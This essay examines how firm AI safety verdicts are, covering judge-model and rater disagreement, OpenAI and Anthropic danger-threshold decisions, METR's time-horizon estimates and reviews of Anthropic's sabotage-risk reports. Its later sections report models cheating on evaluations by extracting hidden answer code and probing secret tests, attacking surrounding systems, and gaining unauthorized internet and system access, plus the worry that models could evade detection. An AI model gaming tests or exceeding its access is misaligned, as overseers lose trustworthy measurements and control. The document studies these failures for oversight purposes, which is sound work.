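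In an earlier exercise, reported in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, people reviewed judge models' verdicts on ordinary conversations in ten languages. Seah and colleagues think the judge models disagreed with people less often in that exercise than in the later one, although the two used different models and topics.

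The agents also behaved differently from one attempt to the next. In the cybersecurity part of the later exercise, two agents tried each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. One agent solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not others. A correct verdict on one attempt may therefore be weak evidence about the next, which matters when a company has to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability.

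### When people disagree

*DisaBench* (2026) measured how much people disagree about harm to disabled people. Two annotators labeled each of 525 responses as harmful or safe. They agreed on 382 and disagreed on the other 143, or 27%. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.31. A fifth annotator settled the disputed cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which put the overall share of harmful responses at 23.6%. That share would have been 13% if this annotator had called every disputed response safe, and 40% if they had called every one harmful.

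The annotators who rated the prompts disagreed about how severe the harms were but ranked the categories of harm almost identically, so they seem to have applied different thresholds to a shared ordering. Agreement on the responses was lowest for pity and erasure (ignoring disabled people or their disability) and highest for physical harm and stereotyping.

People agree much more often about other kinds of content. For *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three trained annotators with written guidelines labeled 3,000 responses to prompts about dangers such as suicide and scams, and were unanimous on 92%. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts with detailed specifications for each type of harm agreed on 97.88%. The difference could come from the content, the training or the level of detail in the rules. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150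 requests and found that ratings varied most for requests of middle to high harm. They chose mostly borderline requests, so their data show where people disagree but not how often a developer would encounter such cases.

A table of votes shows how close each verdict is to changing. In this example, which uses invented numbers, five raters judge 100 responses and the majority decides. The ρ column uses the formula for arguments that count subclaims, treating each vote as one piece of evidence.

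| Votes for unsafe | Votes for safe | Responses | ρ | Would one changed vote reverse the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 1.67 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 2 | No |
| 0 | 5 | 55 | 1.67 | No |

If one of the five raters on each response changed sides, as many as 12 of the 100 verdicts could change. That would happen if the rater always left the majority. A randomly chosen rater would be in the majority three times out of five on a 3–2 vote, so about 7 verdicts would change. The majority calls 23 responses unsafe. That number could fall to 18 if only unsafe verdicts changed, or rise to 30 if only safe verdicts changed.

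The same calculation applies to the real votes in *SimpleSafetyTests*, except that each rater is a third of the panel. The three raters split on 250 of the 3,000 responses, so changing one vote on each of these could reverse 8.3% of the verdicts. Changing a randomly chosen rater's vote on each would reverse 5.6% on average.

A small panel can also vote unanimously when the public is divided. If 20% of all possible raters would call a response unsafe, three random raters will all call it safe about half the time. If 40% would call it unsafe, a panel of three will call it unsafe by majority vote 35% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who is on the panel. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* warns for this reason that majority labels, and even unanimous ones, can be unreliable when few people rate each item. Some raters in that study also contradicted themselves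 when they judged the same conversation a second time.

The calculations above assume that votes change independently, but a strict rater tends to score most responses low. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated an AI system's responses about mental health. One expert gave 332 of 360 responses the same low score for keeping appropriate boundaries, while another spread their scores over the three highest values. Replacing one with the other would change many verdicts in the same direction.

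### An unreliable judge or an unclear question

One way to find the cause of a reversal is to check whether people also disagree about the item. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models labeled texts for studies that were not about safety. The models agreed with a human rater 89% of the time when two other people had agreed on the text, and 66% when those two had disagreed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a judge model giving yes-or-no verdicts matched the human raters on 93% of the responses about which all five had agreed. Much of the apparent error therefore comes from questions that people also find hard.

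Weng and colleagues found that 18% to 43% of all changes in a judge's verdicts came from equivalent rewrites of the policy on clear records, where the question itself cannot have caused the change. The judges also tended to change their verdicts on different records. If the difficulty lay mostly in the records, several judges should have changed their verdicts on the same ones.

Better definitions can reduce the disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that three models given the same detailed definition were unanimous more often than three human annotators in every harm category compared. Some of the human disagreement arose because annotators mistakenly put a conversation under a neighboring category, such as financial harm, instead of asking whether it met the definition of non-violent crime. But the models'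 agreement could also come from a shared mistake.

A judge that never changes its verdict may be ignoring relevant input. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by giving them new information about the context or a different definition of safety. The judges could use new information, but they seldom changed a verdict when the context or definition conflicted with their prior assumptions. The lowest possible reversal rate is therefore a poor target, since a judge could reach it by calling everything safe.

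None of these studies had anyone search for the most stable argument behind a verdict. Half of Zhang's prompts had the judge break a response into claims, but they fixed the form of the argument in advance by counting the whole response as harmful if any claim was dangerous. A reversal therefore doesn't prove that no stable argument exists. In one of Weng and colleagues' examples, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but a judge called the record unsafe on every run. The judge changed its verdict to safe after the team moved the policy's exceptions to the front, although none of them applied. Although the judge was unreliable, a debater could have defended the right verdict with two subclaims that anyone can check, that the agent refused and that it took no harmful action. An argument that needs both subclaims has a ρ of 2.

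In the case of the patient's data sent to the doctor, reviewers can agree on everything the agent did and still disagree about whether the rule allows it. More evidence about the agent will not settle that disagreement. If the institutes had decided beforehand that such data must always be anonymous, reviewers would only have needed to check the message the agent sent.

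## How companies decide that a model has crossed a danger threshold

The largest AI developers define danger thresholds before they have a model to apply them to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of dangerous capability and sets requirements for each. OpenAI may not release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets similar thresholds for Claude models.

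OpenAI's August 2025 decision about GPT-5 and biology shows how a company goes from defining a threshold to choosing safeguards. OpenAI defined High capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI and outside groups tested GPT-5, and OpenAI published the results. On a virology test run by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, GPT-5 scored 41% and human experts scored 23%. On questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert, who scored 63%, but not the experts' consensus score of 80%.

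The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommended treating GPT-5 as High. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed biology instructions that could be used for good or harm. Two automated monitors covered all of its traffic, and OpenAI could ban users who kept asking for such help.

The definition describes a novice succeeding in a laboratory, and none of these tests measures that. In the trial with 153 novices, AI models from that period did not raise the success rate, despite their high scores on written tests. Someone therefore has to judge how much a model's test score reveals about whether it would help a novice succeed, and the verdict depends heavily on that judgment.

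### A precautionary High

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could use a computer terminal and connect to a user's other applications. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, which it had not done for any earlier release. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent met the definition of High, and it described the choice as precautionary.

OpenAI classed ChatGPT Agent as High, but it had released o3 three months earlier without that classification. Test scores do not explain the difference. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a summary of the published evidence, reports that the agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. The agent's tools may account for part of the difference, since an agent can act on what it knows. OpenAI also seems to have changed the burden of proof. It applied the safeguards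 because the agent might have the capability, without waiting for proof that it did.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, approved of the decision. NTI's *Risky Business* presents classifying a model without definitive evidence as a practice other developers could copy.

Because of this decision, OpenAI's argument for releasing ChatGPT agent was the first to depend on safeguards. OpenAI had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities.

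### Three statements about Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) of every severity. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

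On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments from the previous few days. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra did meet it. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level.

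The evidence became more direct in those 25 days. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two unknown flaws during it. In expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

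Someone could still dispute the verdict on a strict reading of the definition, which requires exploits for "many" systems. The expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. But the main finding, that Astra can break into well-protected software without a person guiding each step, is stable. An engineer can rerun the exploit to check it, the argument has few parts, and a second working exploit supports the first.

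OpenAI acted before it had this evidence. On August 7 it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it put monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, after a separate incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The September verdict mattered more for the release, in which OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

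### Verdicts that depend on another model

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.

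When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concluded that this model did not cross the CB-2 threshold either. On the automated tests, Opus 5 was level with Mythos 5 or slightly ahead. In one test, each model received RNA sequences with measured scores and had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score well. Anthropic compared the models with 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Opus 5 beat their 75th percentile on both parts, and its median prediction score was higher than that of Mythos 5.

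Anthropic's main reason for placing Opus 5 below Mythos 5 was a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein design project by itself. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings. In one run it gave up on part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced nothing.

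Three runs are weak evidence for a difference between two models. If both models had a one-in-three chance of finishing the project, there would still be about a 15% chance that Mythos 5 would succeed and both Opus 5 runs would fail. Anthropic also saw why Opus 5 failed, which strengthens the evidence. The model spent hours building and debugging elaborate checks of its own work, as it had in other tasks. But a better prompt might reduce this habit, and a malicious team would have time to look for one.

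The argument for the verdict requires both that Mythos 5 is below the threshold and that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5, so ρ is 2 at this split. Anthropic had already called the judgment about Mythos 5 unclear, and the claim that Opus 5 is weaker depends mainly on the design project. Anthropic did not run trials with human participants or have experts probe Opus 5 for dangerous knowledge, because it had concluded that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5. Those tests could have checked that conclusion.

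Other verdicts also rely on comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as no advance on the more capable Opus and Mythos models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes that earlier card for basing some reassuring conclusions on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. Its criticism is that some verdicts are more confident than the methods allow, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

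Comparing a new model with an older one saves a lot of work, and it is reasonable when the older model is far below the threshold. When the older model is close to the threshold, each new model can be slightly stronger than the last without looking different in the tests. Anthropic puts Opus 5 at 162.1 on its general capability index and Mythos 5 at 161.3, with uncertainty of about four points either way. A gain of two points would be hard to detect, but five such gains in a row would add up to ten points. Anthropic can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed reference.

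### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can also be met in two ways. One is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is that AI dramatically accelerates progress, which Anthropic assesses by asking whether AI has doubled the speed of the company's own progress for a sustained period. To judge that a model has not crossed the threshold, Anthropic must conclude that neither condition is met.

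Until early 2026, Anthropic could rely on tests of research skill, because a model that failed tasks that took an expert a day or a week could not do an expert's job. Recent models pass nearly all of these tasks. Opus 5, for example, made one program 449 times faster, and Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to about 40 hours of human work. Anthropic still publishes the results but no longer bases its decision on them.

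Staff opinion took over some of this role. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi called Anthropic's decision to keep that model at ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, non-trivial. By the next release, the verdict on autonomy depended mainly on an internal survey of 16 people and on qualitative impressions, according to the critical essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, which adds that Anthropic openly described the model as in a "gray zone". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought that the company had made the right decision but that its process was breaking down and would not reliably get the right answer on Opus 5.

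A survey of 16 people leaves a lot of room for error. Even if all 16 gave the same answer, up to 17% of similar staff could disagree (at 95% confidence). The respondents also share an employer and a set of tools, so their errors are probably correlated. People who work with a model every day may also misjudge how much time it saves them. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, found little or no benefit for experienced programmers using early-2025 tools.

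For Opus 5, Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's daily use of the model. The model did not seem close to replacing them, especially senior staff. To judge the pace of progress, Anthropic used its capability index and internal measures that combine direct estimates of productivity with data on how much staff use AI and how much of their output involves it. It publishes only some of these internal measures, for competitive reasons. It concluded that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work but had not doubled the pace of progress, and that most of the gain was in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgment.

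A calculation with invented numbers shows how sensitive this conclusion could be. Suppose the threshold is a twofold speedup in research, and AI makes coding five times as fast but leaves other work unchanged. If coding used to take 60% of the time, a project now takes 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52 of its former time, a speedup of 1.9. If coding used to take 65%, the speedup is 2.1. The verdict would depend on a five-point difference in how researchers used to spend their time, which few companies could measure that accurately. If coding took only 30% of the time, even instant coding would bring a speedup of only 1.4, so errors in estimating how much AI speeds up coding would not change the verdict.

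Anthropic does not publish enough to show which of these cases is closer to the truth. Its claim that Opus 5 could not replace its staff seems to have a wide margin, but that margin does not help answer the question about doubling. The index adds a little support. Opus 5 is above the historical trend, as the Mythos models are, but Anthropic sees no further acceleration, though it concedes that the evidence is not conclusive.

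### METR's margin

METR's main measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Its reports let readers follow one margin over ten months.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. According to OpenAI's summary, METR thought it unlikely that GPT-5 could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, sabotage AI development or sustain itself independently of people. It added that these conclusions held "with some margin" and would probably remain true after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. The time horizon had grown by a factor of 1.5 between those two models, so METR was allowing for an increase to a little over three hours.

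METR wanted a margin because companies use a model internally before outsiders test it, and someone could steal the model during that time. If METR had found a serious risk, the best time to add safeguards would already have passed.

In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and tested how much the estimate depended on its own choices. METR had given the model no credit for tasks on which it cheated, and counting those as successes raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and doing both raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes. METR then projected the trend six months ahead on aggressive assumptions and thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. It judged that even 20 hours was below the level needed for the dangers it was studying, so none of these changes altered its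 verdict.

METR also made an argument that did not depend on the exact time horizon. Reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it by hand, at least in some areas. A tenfold speedup would therefore require almost full automation with very little human checking. By the arithmetic used above for Anthropic, a tenfold threshold is much harder to reach than a twofold one, and small errors in assumptions about tools or working time matter less.

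The margin looked different when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways, and the table compares the results with the 20 hours it had considered safe in 2025.

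| Model and treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Compared with 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.25 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours | One ninth |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, cheating counted as failure | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | One seventh |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, cheating counted as success | 3.8 hours | Up to about 10 hours | One fifth |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Just over half |
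| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range of the tasks | Over 13 times |

METR had judged that models below 20 hours were safe from these particular risks, without claiming that models above 20 hours were dangerous. But the same scoring choice changed the estimate by a factor of 1.4 in 2025 and by a factor of at least 24 in 2026. Even the lowest estimate for Sol has a confidence interval extending to twice the 20-hour mark.

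Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the tasks take people from a few minutes to a whole day. Results of 71 or 270 hours therefore come from extending a curve far beyond the data. In November 2025, METR combined the best result of any model on each task and got a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15.5 without the faulty tasks. Even Sol's most cautious estimate was within this range.

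METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and its conclusion was the same for all three. It believed that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It inferred from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

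The verdict was stable in one sense, because it did not rely on either the 11.3-hour or the 270-hour figure. But it had lost its most direct evidence. In 2025 METR could show that the model was well short of a level it had examined. In 2026 it argued that Sol resembled other models, which is reassuring only if those models are safe. Cheating may also have inflated the other benchmark scores, but this would not undermine the conclusion, because it would make Sol look more capable than it is. An unexpected jump in ability that those benchmarks missed would undermine it.

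The test also contributed to Sol's cheating. METR thinks the instructions and exact wording of tasks can influence how often models cheat, so different wording might have led to fewer cheating attempts and a usable measurement.

### The verdicts side by side

| Model and date | Threshold | Main evidence | Verdict | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | Test scores close to o3's | Treated as High | No definitive evidence, a precaution |
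| GPT-5, August 2025 | Tenfold speedup of AI research | Time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes | Unlikely to be crossed | "With some margin" |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | CB-2 | Significant help to well-resourced attackers when safeguards are off | Not crossed | "Much less clear" than before |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Fully automated AI research | Other benchmarks and the long-term trend | Not crossed | No robust time horizon |
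| Opus 5, July 2026 | CB-2 | Level with Mythos 5 on automated tests, behind it in a design project | Not crossed | No reservation about the verdict |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Automated AI research | Staff experience, capability index, internal measures | Not crossed | Trend not conclusive |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 7, 2026 | Critical, cyber | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Cannot rule out | Preliminary |
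| GPT-6 Astra, September 1, 2026 | Critical, cyber | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Crossed | Firm |

The firmest verdict in the table, that a model has a dangerous capability, is based on a demonstration. Most verdicts that a model lacks a capability come with a reservation. We would expect this difference from the values of ρ for the two kinds of argument, because one success is enough to prove an ability that no single failure can disprove.

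The last column contains only phrases. "With some margin" and "much less clear" show which way the companies' confidence is moving, but readers can't use them to calculate whether an ordinary error would reverse the verdict. Among these cases, only the time horizon provides numbers for that calculation, and the numbers for Sol are unreliable.

### Whether the threshold is crossed and whether safeguards should apply

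A company can decide to apply safeguards without first determining whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent and again with Astra on August 7. Because the acceptable chance of a catastrophe can be far below 50%, waiting until a crossing is more likely than not would often mean waiting too long.

A precautionary rule also changes what a debater has to argue. Suppose there are ten ways a model could turn out to have a dangerous capability. To rule the capability out, the company has to exclude all ten, so ρ is 10. To show that it cannot rule the capability out, the company needs only one way that remains open, so ρ is 1 however many ways there are. There can therefore be a stable argument for "we cannot rule out Critical" when there is none for either "the model is Critical" or "the model is not Critical".

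When Anthropic assessed Opus 5 for CB-1 capabilities, the model scored 0.802 on one of the virology tasks, where Anthropic considered any score above 0.80 notable. If the CB-1 decision had depended on that task, a score 0.003 lower could have reversed it. But Anthropic had already chosen to treat weaker models as having CB-1 capabilities, because it found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passed the threshold. The safeguards would therefore have applied to Opus 5 even if it had scored 0.7.

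However, the rule creates a new line, and some models will be close to it. Suppose capability is a single number, the danger threshold is at 0, and tests are typically off by 0.5 in either direction. If a model measures −0.2, a repeat of the tests would put it over the threshold about 39% of the time. If the company applies safeguards to every model that measures above −1.5, a repeat would change the decision about this model only 3% of the time. Decisions about models that measure close to −1.5 are now the unstable ones, but a model that measures −1.5 has only about a 0.1% chance of really being over the danger threshold, so mistakes there are much less dangerous.

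Companies don't always treat a threshold as crossed when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the CB-1 safeguards because it was unsure whether the model had crossed that threshold, but when it was unsure whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold, it concluded that the model had not. Its safeguards didn't depend entirely on the CB-2 verdict, however. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Mythos-class model for general use, it gave the model new safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges) because models of this class could help attackers with cyber operations and biological research.

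### What precaution costs

Safeguards also stop legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's classifiers were stricter than ideal and sometimes reacted to harmless requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported a similar warning that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but when software connects to Astra directly, the task ends.

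False alarms interrupt long tasks most often. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000, it interrupts 0.2% of 20-action tasks and 18% of 2,000-action tasks. False alarms can also harm safety by blocking security teams, who need the same skills as attackers to find and fix flaws. Companies can reduce these problems by making the safeguards more precise. With Opus 5, Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps programmers repair their own software, but kept blocking searches of compiled programs, a method attackers use more often.

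When a company applies safeguards as a precaution, its safety argument depends on whether they work, which can also be a close question. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get around the restrictions on cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers, monitoring or action against users' accounts have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

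OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding systems when they could not solve a task. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI regards this as evidence of better alignment, and its changes to training make that plausible. But METR had warned in June that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The same result could therefore count for or against the safeguards, depending on whether a reviewer believes the model is honest.

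Precaution can also hide how uncertain a company is. "Treated as High" could mean that the company sees a 5% or a 90% chance that the model meets the definition. Anthropic says that once the relevant safeguards are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it may discuss the question in less detail. That makes sense for a single release, but it causes trouble later if someone gets around the safeguards and it matters again how dangerous the model is, or if the company judges its next model by comparing it with this one.

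A company can also answer the two questions separately in public. It could report a 30% chance that a model meets the CB-2 definition and apply the full safeguards anyway. Outside experts could then dispute the 30% estimate without delaying the safeguards.

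## Outside reviews, halted training runs and withdrawn releases

Sometimes an outside reviewer rejects part of the argument for a safety verdict, or an event contradicts one of the argument's assumptions, and the developer then keeps or changes the verdict. Nobody controls these unplanned tests, so they can't give a value for ρ, but they do show which subclaims a verdict could do without.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

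Anthropic was the first leading developer to publish a full argument that one of its models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) judged this "sabotage risk" to be very low but not negligible. Bowman (2025), who led the work, writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine representative pathways to catastrophe.

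An internal team and METR both reviewed the report. METR read an unredacted version and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Little depended on this verdict, because Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would call for such a report.

Bowman also found that the usual safety argument, which treats capability, alignment and control as three pillars, did not suit current models. If any one pillar could support the conclusion alone, ρ would be 1. But Bowman noted that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, so a developer can no longer rely on the capability pillar.

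Anthropic's later arguments have more connected parts. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 starts from what earlier models and the training process would lead one to expect. It then claims that alignment tests found no dangerous, coherent goals and that the model was unable to undermine those tests. If the model could have undermined them, the results would be little evidence that it lacks such goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in some places. Anthropic revised the report within three weeks, and METR reviewed it again.

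METR was more critical of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). One section argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, even with the changes Anthropic planned to make. METR thought the overall argument was not rigorous enough and objected to how Anthropic had interpreted some of its results.

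METR's finding was about the argument and does not imply that the risk was high. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly summed up a METR review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026, saying that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

### Why "very low" became "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents but was not slowing development broadly.

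Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations, because a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. It also describes a UK AISI report that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these evaluations.

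According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" but raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty. Senior people at the company argued on both sides.

The argument has seven main claims, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through them one by one.

| Claim | Thezvi's view |
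|---|---|
| 1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Probably true for now, but a model might behave differently in tests |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable if it covers only catastrophic harm |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Agrees, with doubts about the arguments |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Probably true, but the arguments are weak |
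| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Skeptical of several supporting arguments |
| 6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | Disagrees, since people are unlikely to stop what they have not detected |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Disagrees |

Thezvi still accepted "low" as the overall rating. This is possible because the argument makes two separate claims about each kind of misalignment, that the danger is small and that safeguards would probably stop it. If either is enough, losing claim 6 doesn't matter as long as claim 3 holds. Claims 1 and 7 have no backup. Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 were false, and claims about the listed threats don't cover a threat missing from the list.

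Counted this way, ρ is 4. Claims 1 and 7 contribute 1 each, claims 3 and 6 together contribute 1, and claims 2, 4 and 5 together contribute 1 because claim 5 backs up both of the others. If every claim has to hold, ρ is 7. With a 5% chance of error on each claim, the conclusion could be wrong up to 20% of the time in the first case and up to 35% in the second. By this count, rejecting claim 7 overturns "very low". Thezvi solved this by accepting a weaker conclusion that leaves some room for an unknown threat.

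The formula from Ord and colleagues can also describe Anthropic's own change. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if the argument is sound and 1% if it has a serious flaw. With a 2% chance of a flaw, the total risk is about 0.03%. If incidents lead the company to raise its estimate of that chance to 10%, the total rises to about 0.11%. If "very low" meant anything under 0.1%, the rating would change even though every step of the argument looked as good as before. Anthropic has not published figures like these, so outsiders can't tell how close it was to the threshold.

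The incidents also weakened one part of Anthropic's reassurance, the claim that it would notice if its models misbehaved. Thezvi pointed out that models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in an evaluation, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 to check the draft report against internal messages and documents. The model called the misalignment section largely faithful but found part of the report more reassuring than the evidence allowed. It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has trained on a test may pass it without having the quality the test measures, so this bears directly on claim 3. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and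 published the report without addressing them in more detail. The review shows that the claims were open to dispute inside the company, but it is weak support for the verdict because one Claude model was judging an assessment of others.

The report also corrected an earlier verdict on chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so conversations the filters would have flagged could be found only by going back to the raw transcripts.

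Anthropic later had a model search the messages, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", because its February report had not considered these platforms. It also thought the discovery made similar unknown problems more likely.

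This correction was based on a single finding, that the filters did not run in one place. The finding disproved the claim that Anthropic's list of threat paths was complete, but it did not show that the filters were weak.

### A twofold threshold and a twofold estimate

In August 2026, Anthropic still judged that AI's effect on the company's own progress was below its twofold threshold. In November, METR published an outside estimate almost exactly at that threshold.

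METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the confidence interval as about 1.3 to 3 times. Based on this result, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in its policy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

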